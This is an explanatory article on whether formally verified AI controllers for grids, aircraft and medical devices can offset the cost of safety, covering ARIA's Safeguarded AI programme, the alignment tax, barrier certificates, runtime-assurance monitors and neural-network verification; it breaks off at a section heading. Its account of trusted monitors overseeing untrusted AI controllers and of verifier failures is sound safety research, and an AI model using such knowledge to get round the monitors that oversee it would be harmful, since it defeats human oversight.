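# Verified AI controllers in regulated safety-critical markets: can they offset the cost of safety?

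## What is the bet on verified AI in regulated markets?

A verified controller is a control system with a mathematical proof that it behaves safely. It might balance a power grid, fly an aircraft or run a medical device, and in current research it usually contains parts that learned their behaviour from data. The proof covers a stated safety requirement and assumes that a mathematical description of the controller's surroundings is accurate. Most AI products on sale have no such proof. The companies that make chatbots and coding agents instead test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. These models are unverified general AI.

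Proving a system safe costs money and often reduces its performance, so suppliers of proven systems start at a disadvantage. Some AI safety researchers think suppliers can overcome this by selling first to customers who already have to insist on evidence, in aviation, electricity supply or medical devices. Such a first market is called a wedge, meaning one where the seller's product has an advantage and from which the seller can expand. The bet is that verified controllers can enter these markets, and that success there can offset the disadvantage of safety in competition with unverified general AI. Its best-known advocate is David Dalrymple ("davidad"), who set up a research programme on the idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research.

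### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define an AI system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts, including what is uncertain about it. It is used to work out what would happen if the system took a given action. Some uncertain events, such as a gust of wind, can be given a probability. For others, the modeller lists the possibilities without saying how likely each one is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this for people, whom nobody can model accurately. The world model would allow each person a set of possible behaviours,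 and the proof would have to cover all of them.

A safety specification states precisely what must not happen, often as an upper bound on the probability of harm. ARIA's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), gives an example that compares two runs of a world model under the same unknowns, one with the AI controller in charge and one with the controller doing nothing. The probability that someone comes to harm in the first run who would have been unharmed in the second must be below 1 in 10,000. The specification compares the two runs because a grid controller should not fail its test over a blackout that would have happened anyway.

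The verifier is the procedure for showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case it produces a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI can search for it and a small trusted program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), with ordinary testing near the bottom. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much it has left unchecked.

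These guarantees are only as good as the world model. By the paper's formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a perfect proof over n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an illustrative ε of 1 in 10,000 and a run of 1,000 steps, that is about 0.905. A wrong model need not lead to an accident, so the true risk may be much lower, but the provable allowance for failure has gone from 1 in 10,000 per step to nearly 1 in 10 over the whole run. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them where an auditor can see them.

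Testing is much easier than verification, but its results may not hold when conditions change. A test fleet that drives a million miles without trouble supports an estimate of less than one failure per million miles, but only while the roads stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. The paper draws a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already face exceptionally strict certification, and the paper calls for standards at least as strict for AI systems that are as dangerous, with the burden of proof on the developer.

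The method is also easiest to apply in these sectors. Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and they routinely write specifications for controllers, such as staying inside a region or keeping a set distance from an obstacle. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the world. So there are both commercial and technical reasons to start with controllers.

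The ARIA thesis turns the approach into a workflow that Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper. AI models help people write the world model and specification, other AI models search for a proof, and the controller goes into service only after a checker accepts its certificate. A related design, runtime assurance, does part of the checking during operation. A simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a proven but lower-performing backup when it can no longer confirm that the next action is safe.

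### The alignment tax

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people want. The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. The earliest use cited in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the notion to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. The blog post *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularising it.

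The underlying argument is older than the phrase. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a careful project needs extra code and testing and cannot always do things the fastest way. He put up for debate the proposition that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike draws on his experience training language models at OpenAI to split the cost of safety into three parts. The first is a performance tax, which makes the model worse at something customers want. Leike converts this into money by estimating how much extra computing the safer model needs to catch up. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The second is a development tax, the spending on staff, data and computing. For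 InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that this was 5 to 20% of what it had cost to develop the underlying model, GPT-3. The third is delay. OpenAI's first pass at this training took about nine months, and later ones took about three.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax may be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. But the tax is not inevitable and can even be negative. People who compared answers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because the larger model had not been trained to be helpful. This is weak evidence about verified systems, since training a model to be helpful is very different from proving that it is safe, and Leike's comparison left out the effect of content restrictions.

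Developers could be willing to pay the alignment tax, which Christiano lists as one way of dealing with it, according to LessWrong's *Alignment tax*. Researchers could also reduce the tax, the subject of much of Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). The bet on regulated markets adds another option, which is to leave the tax in place and earn the money back elsewhere.

### Two claims

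The bet has two parts. The entry claim is that verified AI can win customers in regulated safety-critical markets. The offset claim is that success there can make up for its alignment tax relative to unverified general AI.

The offset claim depends on the entry claim, since a supplier with no customers has nothing to offset the cost of safety with. But the entry claim could be true even if the offset claim were false. If an electricity company bought a verified controller next year and recommended it to neighbouring companies, that would be good evidence for entry. It would show almost nothing about whether the sale affected the companies that build general-purpose models or the governments that regulate them, because that depends on how large these markets are relative to the market for general AI.

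ARIA looked for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The thesis uses a game-theoretic argument about rival developers to estimate that safe systems would need an economic return of more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI. An application worth £500 million a year would meet that threshold only if unconstrained AI were worth less than £10 billion a year. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's power grid at £7 billion over 2022/23, and a controller that saved all of it would reach 5% of £140 billion. If general AI would be worth trillions a year, the bet requires many such applications, or a reason to think that success in a few would spread.

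### The buyer's choice

Whether a buyer takes the verified system depends mostly on what else is on offer. Let U be the yearly worth to the buyer of unverified AI, V the worth of verified AI before the cost of proof, C that cost, and P the worth of present practice, meaning whatever the buyer does now. Assume that unverified AI would be an improvement on present practice, so that U is greater than P. In an open market verified AI wins only if

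V − C > U

Where a rule bars unverified AI, U drops out and the condition becomes

V − C > P

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose unverified AI is worth 100 to the buyer, present practice is worth 40, and verified AI is worth 70 minus 10 for the cost of proof. In an open market, verified AI loses to unverified AI, 60 to 100, and even with free proof it would offer only 70. Where regulation keeps unverified AI out, the same product competes only with present practice and wins, 60 to 40. It would keep winning until the cost of proof tripled to 30.

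Real rules are seldom all or nothing. A regulator might admit unverified AI if the supplier pays for long trials, constant monitoring and a human supervisor. If these conditions cost B a year, verified AI comes out ahead when V − C > U − B, which with the same invented numbers means that B must be more than 40. Conditions costing 30 would leave unverified AI at 70, against 60 for verified AI. Verified AI therefore needs a regulator that is much stricter towards systems without proof than towards systems with it. A strict regulator that requires the same trials of both does nothing to close the gap.

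The bar on unverified AI also has to last. Suppose installing the verified controller costs 50 once, on top of the yearly figures. The gain over present practice is 20 a year, so the buyer recovers the outlay in two and a half years. If the regulator admits unverified AI after two years, the buyer is still 10 short and could now choose a rival product worth 100. A buyer who expects this has a reason to wait, so the sale may never happen even while the rule is in force.

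While such a bar stands, the buyer forgoes 40 a year, the difference between 100 and 60. This loss grows as unverified AI improves, giving buyers and suppliers more reason to lobby for a change in the rules. The pressure to keep the bar comes from the risk of harm to passengers, patients and people affected by a blackout. U leaves out this harm, except where the buyer has to pay for it, because it measures worth to the buyer alone. Protecting these people is the usual reason for having a regulator. A serious accident with an unverified system would strengthen the bar, while a few years of uneventful use abroad would weaken it.

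Legislation may not be the only thing that keeps unverified AI out of a market. One of the thesis's criteria for a first application is a "need for high trust", by which Dalrymple means that automation already faces serious obstacles there because it isn't reliable enough. Part of that obstacle may be just the buyer's doubt, which is a less dependable barrier for the seller of verified AI than legislation, because it lasts only as long as the unverified product is unreliable or seems so to the buyer.

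### Three doubts

Dalrymple paired each of the thesis's three technical areas with a doubt that a sceptic might raise. The first doubt is that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. ARIA planned to answer it with a tool that would let experts in power grids or epidemics build models and specifications of their own systems without being mathematicians. The doubt is weaker for narrow control problems, where such specifications are already routine, and much stronger for systems that deal with people in open-ended ways.

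The second doubt is that even if someone could write the specification, training a system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive. The plan was to answer this by building a learned controller for an important complex system, in simulation, with proven bounds on its risk, and showing that it performed better and coped better with mishaps than controllers without certificates. What this would show depends on which controllers those are. Elsewhere the thesis gives the goal as improving on "existing operations", and it also requires every application area to have an existing method for comparison. Beating that method would show that V − C exceeds P, but not that it exceeds U, so even complete success by this measure would not show that verified AI can compete in an open market.

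The third doubt is that no one would use such systems because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. Dalrymple proposed to answer it with an example of an organisation that keeps a verified system running in production. One such deployment would be direct evidence for the entry claim and better than any simulation, but its strength would depend heavily on whether the organisation had been free to buy an unverified system.

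ARIA committed £59 million over four years to the attempt. Beyond sales, it hoped for a scientific consensus that developers could use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, which would give rival developers a reason to cooperate instead of racing. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, who had co-written the 2024 paper with sixteen others. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, Ammann kept the aim of verified control in safety-critical sectors but judged a timely international consensus less likely than it had seemed in 2024.

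## How can an AI controller be proved safe?

Suppose a small drone flies along a corridor, and let x be its distance in metres from the centre line, positive on the right and negative on the left. The drone is safe while |x| is at most 1. Once a second the controller moves it sideways by an amount u and a gust pushes it by an amount w, so its next position x′ is

x′ = x + u + w, where |u| ≤ 0.5 and |w| ≤ 0.2

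The steps for proving a controller safe are much the same for this toy as for a real machine. Engineers start by modelling the plant, which is the system being controlled. Here the model is the equation above, which limits the size of the gusts without giving them probabilities. The engineers then state the safety specification, here that |x| never exceeds 1. They train or choose a controller and look for a certificate that it meets the specification. A program checks that the certificate holds at every state the model allows. In service, a monitor watches the controller and steps in if necessary.

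### The drone in the corridor

Suppose the controller is a neural network that learned to fly the corridor quickly, and nobody knows what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Runtime assurance puts a monitor between the network and the motors. The monitor accepts the network's action only if |x + u| is at most 0.8. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over for that second and moves the drone 0.5 metres towards the centre line, or all the way there if it is closer.

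The proof is by induction. Assume |x| ≤ 1 at some step. If the monitor accepts the network's action, the drone is within 0.8 of the centre before the gust and within 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 after it. If the backup takes over, the drone is within 0.5 before the gust and within 0.7 after it. In both cases |x′| ≤ 1, so a drone that starts in the safe region stays there at every later step.

The proof does not depend on what is inside the network. The same proof would hold if the network had a billion parameters or chose its actions at random.

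Now suppose the corridor is windier than the engineers thought and gusts can reach 0.4 metres. The monitor accepts an action that takes the drone to 0.8, a gust adds 0.4, and the drone ends up at 1.2, outside the safe region. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about the wind is false.

If the engineers know about the stronger gusts, they can restore the guarantee by lowering the monitor's limit from 0.8 to 0.6. An accepted action then leaves the drone within 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the backup leaves it within 0.9. However, the monitor overrides the network more often. For example, a move from 0.5 to 0.7, which it used to allow, now triggers the backup. If gusts can exceed 0.5, no controller can restore the guarantee, because a steady wind of, say, 0.6 a second pushes the drone outwards faster than its motors can bring it back.

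### How rare does a strong gust have to be?

Real gusts have no hard limit, so the assumption that they are at most 0.2 can only hold almost always. Let δ be the probability that a gust exceeds 0.2 in any one second. The probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the probability that the drone leaves the safe region during a year is at most 31,536,000 × δ. For this bound to be below 1 in 10,000, δ has to be below about 3.2 in a trillion.

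Measurement alone cannot establish a number that small. If engineers record n independent seconds without a gust above 0.2, they can be 95% confident only that δ is below about 3/n. Showing that δ is below 3 in a trillion would take some 30,000 years of records. In practice, engineers fit a probability distribution to the recorded gusts and extrapolate to stronger ones.

The answer then depends on the distribution's tail. If gusts follow a normal distribution, the target is met when 0.2 is about seven standard deviations from the mean. If they instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails, they would exceed 0.2 about 1,600 times a year, or once every five or six hours. A few days of measurement would expose that error. But if storms that push gusts above 0.2 come once in ten years on average, the yearly bound is about 1 in 10, a thousand times the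 target, and a five-year trial would more likely than not pass without one.

The bound is pessimistic, since a strong gust does no harm when the drone is near the centre. Still, almost all the risk left after the proof comes from the assumption about the tail, and a more rigorous proof would not reduce it.

### Barrier certificates

In the drone example, the drone can always stay inside the safe region. Most machines can't do this from every safe state. A car five metres from a wall and moving at 100 kilometres an hour has not hit anything, but no action can prevent a crash. Engineers therefore look for a smaller region from which the controller can always avoid the unsafe states. A barrier certificate, or control barrier function, is a function B(x) that is zero or more inside this region and negative outside it.

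Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the conditions for a plant that changes continuously according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is how the state moves by itself, and g(x)u is the effect of the control action u. The function B is a barrier certificate if

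- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state x, and
- ∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of [∇B(x)·g(x)u] + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 at every state x where B(x) ≥ 0.

In the second condition, ∇B is the gradient of B, so the first two terms add up to the rate at which B changes when the controller takes the best available action. The function α is increasing and equals zero at zero. Well inside the region, α(B(x)) is large, so B may fall quickly. At the edge it is zero, so some action must exist that stops B from falling. If both conditions hold, some way of controlling the plant will keep it inside the region forever from any state inside it.

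The drone moves in one-second steps, and B(x) = 1 − |x| satisfies the step-by-step version of the condition. From anywhere in the corridor, the best action followed by the worst gust leaves the drone within 0.7 of the centre, so B is at least 0.3 at the next step.

Engineers can write a barrier certificate by hand for simple plants, and can compute one by convex optimisation when the plant's equations are polynomials. For anything more complicated, researchers increasingly train a neural network to serve as the certificate. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) covers learned barrier functions as well as learned Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles to a resting point, and learned contraction metrics, which show that nearby trajectories converge.

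Training usually alternates with checking. A learning algorithm adjusts the network to satisfy the conditions at a sample of states, a verifier searches for a state where they fail, and that state goes into the next round of training. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists. Sampling alone can't prove this, because there are infinitely many states.

Many earlier verifiers relied on SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that look for values satisfying a logical formula, and these become very slow as the network grows. Vertovec and colleagues use linear bound propagation. Their verifier takes a small patch of the state space and finds linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above on that patch. It bounds the network's gradient and the plant in the same way. If the bounds are tight enough to prove the conditions, they hold across the whole patch.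 Otherwise, the verifier splits the patch and tries again. They certified a barrier network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in about 145 seconds, while an SMT solver timed out on the same network.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

A barrier certificate of this kind is all or nothing, which doesn't suit a plant with random disturbances that can occasionally be large. If the modeller can give the disturbance a probability distribution, the specification can be probabilistic. A common example is a reach-avoid specification, which requires that, with probability at least p, the system reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one.

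Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V of the state that satisfies four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- There is some ε > 0 such that, at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x) − ε.

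V is like a gambler's money in a game with unfavourable odds. Someone who starts with £1, can't go into debt and loses on average in every round has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever holding £10,000. For p = 0.9999, the third condition requires V to be at least 10,000 in every unsafe state, so the chance of reaching one is at most 1 in 10,000.

The proof tracks the value of V along a run, freezing it at 0 if the system reaches the target or at 1/(1 − p) if V gets that high. This sequence is a non-negative supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never more than its current one. By a standard theorem, such a sequence reaches a level λ with probability at most its expected starting value divided by λ. Here the starting value is at most 1 and λ is 1/(1 − p), so the probability is at most 1 − p. The run must eventually reach either the target or that level, because otherwise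 V would keep falling by ε on average and become negative. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

A small example with discrete states shows the arithmetic. A machine has states numbered from 0, the target, to 6, which is unsafe. It starts in state 1, and at each step it moves one state down with probability 0.9 and one state up with probability 0.1. Let V = 8ᵏ⁻¹ in state k. Then V is 1 at the start and 8⁵ = 32,768 in the unsafe state. The expected value of V after one step is

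0.9 × 8ᵏ⁻² + 0.1 × 8ᵏ = 0.9125 × 8ᵏ⁻¹

This is a drop of 8.75%, so the fourth condition holds, and the chance of reaching the unsafe state before the target is at most 1 in 32,768. The textbook formula for this kind of random walk gives an exact chance of 1 in 66,430. The certificate overstates the risk by a factor of about two, but this is acceptable because we don't have to solve the system exactly.

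Žikelić and colleagues represent both the controller and V as neural networks and train them together. They tested the method on three simulated control tasks. It can also certify an existing controller, or adjust one that fails. The guarantee has no time limit, but it ends when the system reaches the target. It also requires knowing the distribution of the disturbance, which creates a problem similar to that of the drone's tail. If the real disturbance has fatter tails than the modeled one, V may rise on average where it falls under the model.

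The method in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) breaks a complex task into simpler reach-avoid tasks, each with its own supermartingale, and combines the guarantees. The union bound adds up the subtasks' failure probabilities, so ten subtasks in a row, each certified at 99%, guarantee only 90% for the whole task. Each subtask therefore has to be much safer than the whole task is required to be.

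### Black-box simplex

The drone's monitor and backup are a small example of the simplex architecture, a design for process-control software from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the standard form, in which, before the system goes into service, engineers certify both the backup controller and the module that decides when to switch to it. The drone's backup was easy to certify, but a backup for a group of aircraft on crossing paths is much harder.

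Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for a proven backup. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) The system always keeps a stored plan, which is a list of actions ending in a state where it can safely remain, such as parked at the roadside or flying in circles that don't cross. At every step it does the following:

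1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. An unproven planner extends this into a full plan that starts with the proposed action.
3. The decision module simulates the plan on the model of the plant, allowing for every disturbance in the model.
4. If the whole plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or if the simulation takes too long, the stored plan stays.
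5. The system carries out the next action of the stored plan.

Safety again follows by induction. The stored plan is safe at the beginning, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to carry out. The controller and the planner can be wrong without causing an accident, but the decision module, the model and the initial plan have to be right.

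A decision module could guarantee safety by rejecting every plan, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: its actions always leave a safe way out, the planner always finds one when it exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

In a simulation of seven robots, described by 28 variables, checking a plan against sensor noise took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking it against disturbances at every step took about 2 milliseconds. In a harder simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle at once. The decision module rejected ten plans, and every robot arrived without a collision.

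The largest test had 15 simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of the same circle, with 240 variables between them and imperfect collision-avoidance networks as the planner. Without the decision module, two aircraft collided. With it, the closest pair came within 1,500.5 feet, against a required separation of 1,500. The half-foot margin is narrow because the simulation had no wind or model errors. The requirement itself contained some slack, as a near mid-air collision is usually defined as 500 feet. Computing speed would also matter in a real aircraft. The laptop simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating one minute of flight for all 15 in turn would take about 16 seconds. The system picks a new course every two seconds. A late check is safe because the stored plan takes over, but if most checks are late, the main controller rarely flies the aircraft.

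### How large are the verified networks?

Runtime assurance avoids proving anything about a network, but when engineers want such a proof, the network's size matters a lot. The best evidence on current limits comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

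*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, each run on a single rented cloud computer. Some of the problems appear below, with time limits averaged over each group.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tool has to prove | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller and stability certificate for a simplified drone | 275 | 6 | The drone settles down, for a ring of states around its resting point | about 30 seconds |
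| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Barrier-type conditions at every state within set bounds | about 90 seconds |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance networks | 13,000 | 5 | Sensible advice in certain situations | about 2 minutes |
| Controller that steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | Output stays close to a simpler linear model | 15 minutes |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | Small changes to a given photograph don't change its label | 20 minutes |

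The image classifier is by far the largest network, but the property checked for it covers only tiny changes to a single photograph. A safety certificate has to hold over the whole space of states. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the researchers who supplied the certificate problems say this distinguishes their networks from most of the others. Each certificate network also includes the plant and the controller, because the conditions involve all three. At this level of assurance, the competition's networks have a few thousand parameters and the barrier network that Vertovec and colleagues certified has about 66,000, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3.

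The number of state variables may be a tighter limit than the number of parameters. A verifier that has to cut each variable's range into ten pieces has 100 patches to check with two variables, a million with six and a trillion with twelve. Good bounds and clever splitting reduce the work, but it still grows steeply with the number of variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes training controllers together with stability certificates and checking them with α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. On the hardest system, which has 12 state variables, even an informal search for violations failed, although such searches can handle more variables than proof can. That leaves random sampling, which gives no guarantee.

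Random noise can make safety harder to prove. The method in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) produces controllers and certificates together for systems with continuous noise. Its four test systems include a pendulum with two state variables that must swing upright on limited torque, and a system that would be chaotic even without the noise.

The competition limits running time to keep its computing bill down, whereas an engineer certifying one product could let a verifier run for weeks. But the number of patches grows so quickly with the number of variables that a thousand times more computing would allow only three more variables in the example above. Black-box simplex handled 240 variables because it checks one plan from one state at a time instead of covering the whole space.

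The verifiers can also be wrong. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Under the strict scoring rule, three of the seven tools gave incorrect results or failed to supply a counterexample. SobolBox, whose developer describes its verdicts of safety as unsound, did so 55 times, NeuralSAT 5 times in more than 2,400 solved problems, and CORA twice. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples, which makes the scoring reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details.

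This weakens the idea that a small trusted program can easily check a certificate. A barrier function is a certificate, but when it is a neural network, checking it takes a large and complicated verifier. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A regulator would have more reason to trust such a tool if it also produced a proof that a simpler program could check. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

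### The proof covers the model

The main objection to the whole approach is that even a perfect verifier would prove something only about the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world is not such a system. He expects guarantees to cover, at most, "rough approximations" of how an AI system behaves in the world over short periods.

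One of Dickson's examples is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Another example is self-driving cars, whose developers use formal methods on parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

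Dickson also objects to more ambitious uses of the method. He thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effect on a whole human body over several years, whereas in 2022 simulating a single minimal cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit. It would also require data about the body's starting state that nobody can collect. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says such proposals need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports using AI to write verified software, but considers this approach uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI, which directly challenges the offset claim.

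Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees are about a model and that every model is imperfect. But a proof still carries over to the real world if the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen. The drone's guarantee holds in the real corridor if real gusts never exceed 0.2, even though its model doesn't predict individual gusts. The same reasoning answers the worry about starting conditions, since a model can allow for a range of them.

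Ammann applies this to viruses too. She suggests that scientists could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. They wouldn't need to simulate a body. She admits that this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

In the drone example, widening the model from 0.2 to 0.4 makes it more likely to be true but makes the controller more cautious, and beyond 0.5 nothing can be proved. The approach therefore depends on whether a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ammann's reply called the idea that this is feasible "risible". That judgment seems too strong for drones and similar machines, because engineers have long experience of measuring forces and adding margins, but it is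 much more plausible for the effects of a DNA sequence or a chatbot's advice.

The proof holds if gusts stay below 0.2, and a monitor can check whether they do, so the commenter was wrong to argue that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need one. Ammann wants the monitor to compare incoming data with the model and hand over to a more cautious controller when the two disagree. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, with three extra springs standing in for the soft rubber of the bat. That approximation has no proven error bound, but a monitor could detect when the real ball stops behaving like the simulated one. A monitor helps only if it gets some warning. If gusts rise from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.19 over a month, it can signal in time that a lower limit is needed, but if the first sign of trouble is a gust of 0.4, the drone may already be at 1.2.

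Defenders of the approach also think Dickson overstates what its supporters promise. He takes them to be claiming failure rates of 0%, but Agustín Martínez Suñé points out in a comment that the original paper allows specifications that only limit the probability of harm. Another commenter under Dickson's essay objects that the paper never proposed simulating human bodies and was concerned with narrower checks, such as machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Ammann responds to the complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods by arguing that short periods may be enough. In a simplex design, the main controller only has to keep the system within reach of a safe fallback for the next few steps, and the check is then repeated.

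The two sides are closer on controllers than on anything else. Ammann thinks the method suits areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but she doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. Dickson expects formal verification to make cars and drones safer by checking their approximate models in real time. Companies would sell products like these in regulated markets, so his strongest objections are to uses that the entry claim doesn't depend on. A regulator would still face the objection that someone has to vouch for the model, and that the proof doesn't show how likely the model is to be right.

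Dickson's last point does apply to controllers. A buyer with a valid proof still has to know that it describes the machine in front of them, and he thinks that would take intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann proposes using cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a certificate to a particular system. These could show that the drone is running the software named in the certificate. Somebody would still have to test the motor, because the proof also assumes that it moves the drone as far as the controller commands, and a worn motor may not.

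## What does the proof cost, and is AI making it cheaper?

Testing the drone's motor takes time and money, and so does everything else that makes a proof true of a real machine. The alignment tax on a verified controller has four parts:

- performance, because a provably safe controller is often more cautious than it needs to be
- labour, to build the world model, the specification and the proof
- delay, while rivals without a proof are already on sale
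- upkeep, because the supplier has to redo some of the work when the machine or its surroundings change

Leike's breakdown for language models did not include upkeep. Upkeep matters here because a proof covers only one version of a system and one model of its environment. In the buyer's calculation, caution lowers V, and the other three parts add to C.

### Lost performance

When engineers allowed for stronger gusts in the corridor, the monitor had to override the drone's network more often. *Neural Barriers* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated obstacle avoidance, where a controller designed for the worst error in its model was safe but overly conservative. The paper's remedy is to estimate the model's error during operation. As data come in, the estimate gets tighter and the controller can use a smaller safety margin.

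Several recent experiments have tested certified and uncertified controllers on the same task. *SMC-ES* (2026) trained formally verified controllers for simulated robots that must move without exceeding a speed limit. It compared them with published results for PPO-Lag, a common training method that penalises violations but does not prove that a controller is safe. The verified controllers had no violations on any robot.

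| Robot | Reward, verified | Reward, PPO-Lag | Difference | Violations, PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | 6,587 | −5% | 18.95 |
| Ant | 3,016 | 3,222 | −6% | 5.43 |
| Walker | 3,099 | 2,757 | +12% | 4.90 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | 1,348 | +17% | 22.30 |

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reports a gain for every repaired controller. Its five neural controllers for adaptive cruise control collided in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs each. After repair and certification, none collided, and the average reward rose from about 2,430 to 3,860. The unrepaired controllers' rewards varied greatly from run to run, which suggests that crashes lowered their averages.

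In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), by contrast, uncertified methods earned more reward than the verified one in several tasks, but all of those methods had very poor safety records. An unproven safety filter may not help much. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), a learned filter that met the barrier conditions only at sampled states kept 46.4% of 1,000 runs safe.

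These results suggest that certification lowers performance only slightly on simulated control tasks, and sometimes improves it. But the uncertified controllers in them are a poor stand-in for U. Nobody would buy a cruise control that crashes in a quarter of runs, so the real competitor is an unverified product that its maker has tested and improved until it rarely fails. A safe controller's advantage could shrink against such a product. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied learners with a shield, which blocks actions that a model of the environment rates as too risky. Shielded learners beat unshielded ones when data were scarce, but their performance mostly converged once there was enough data.

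### Labour before AI

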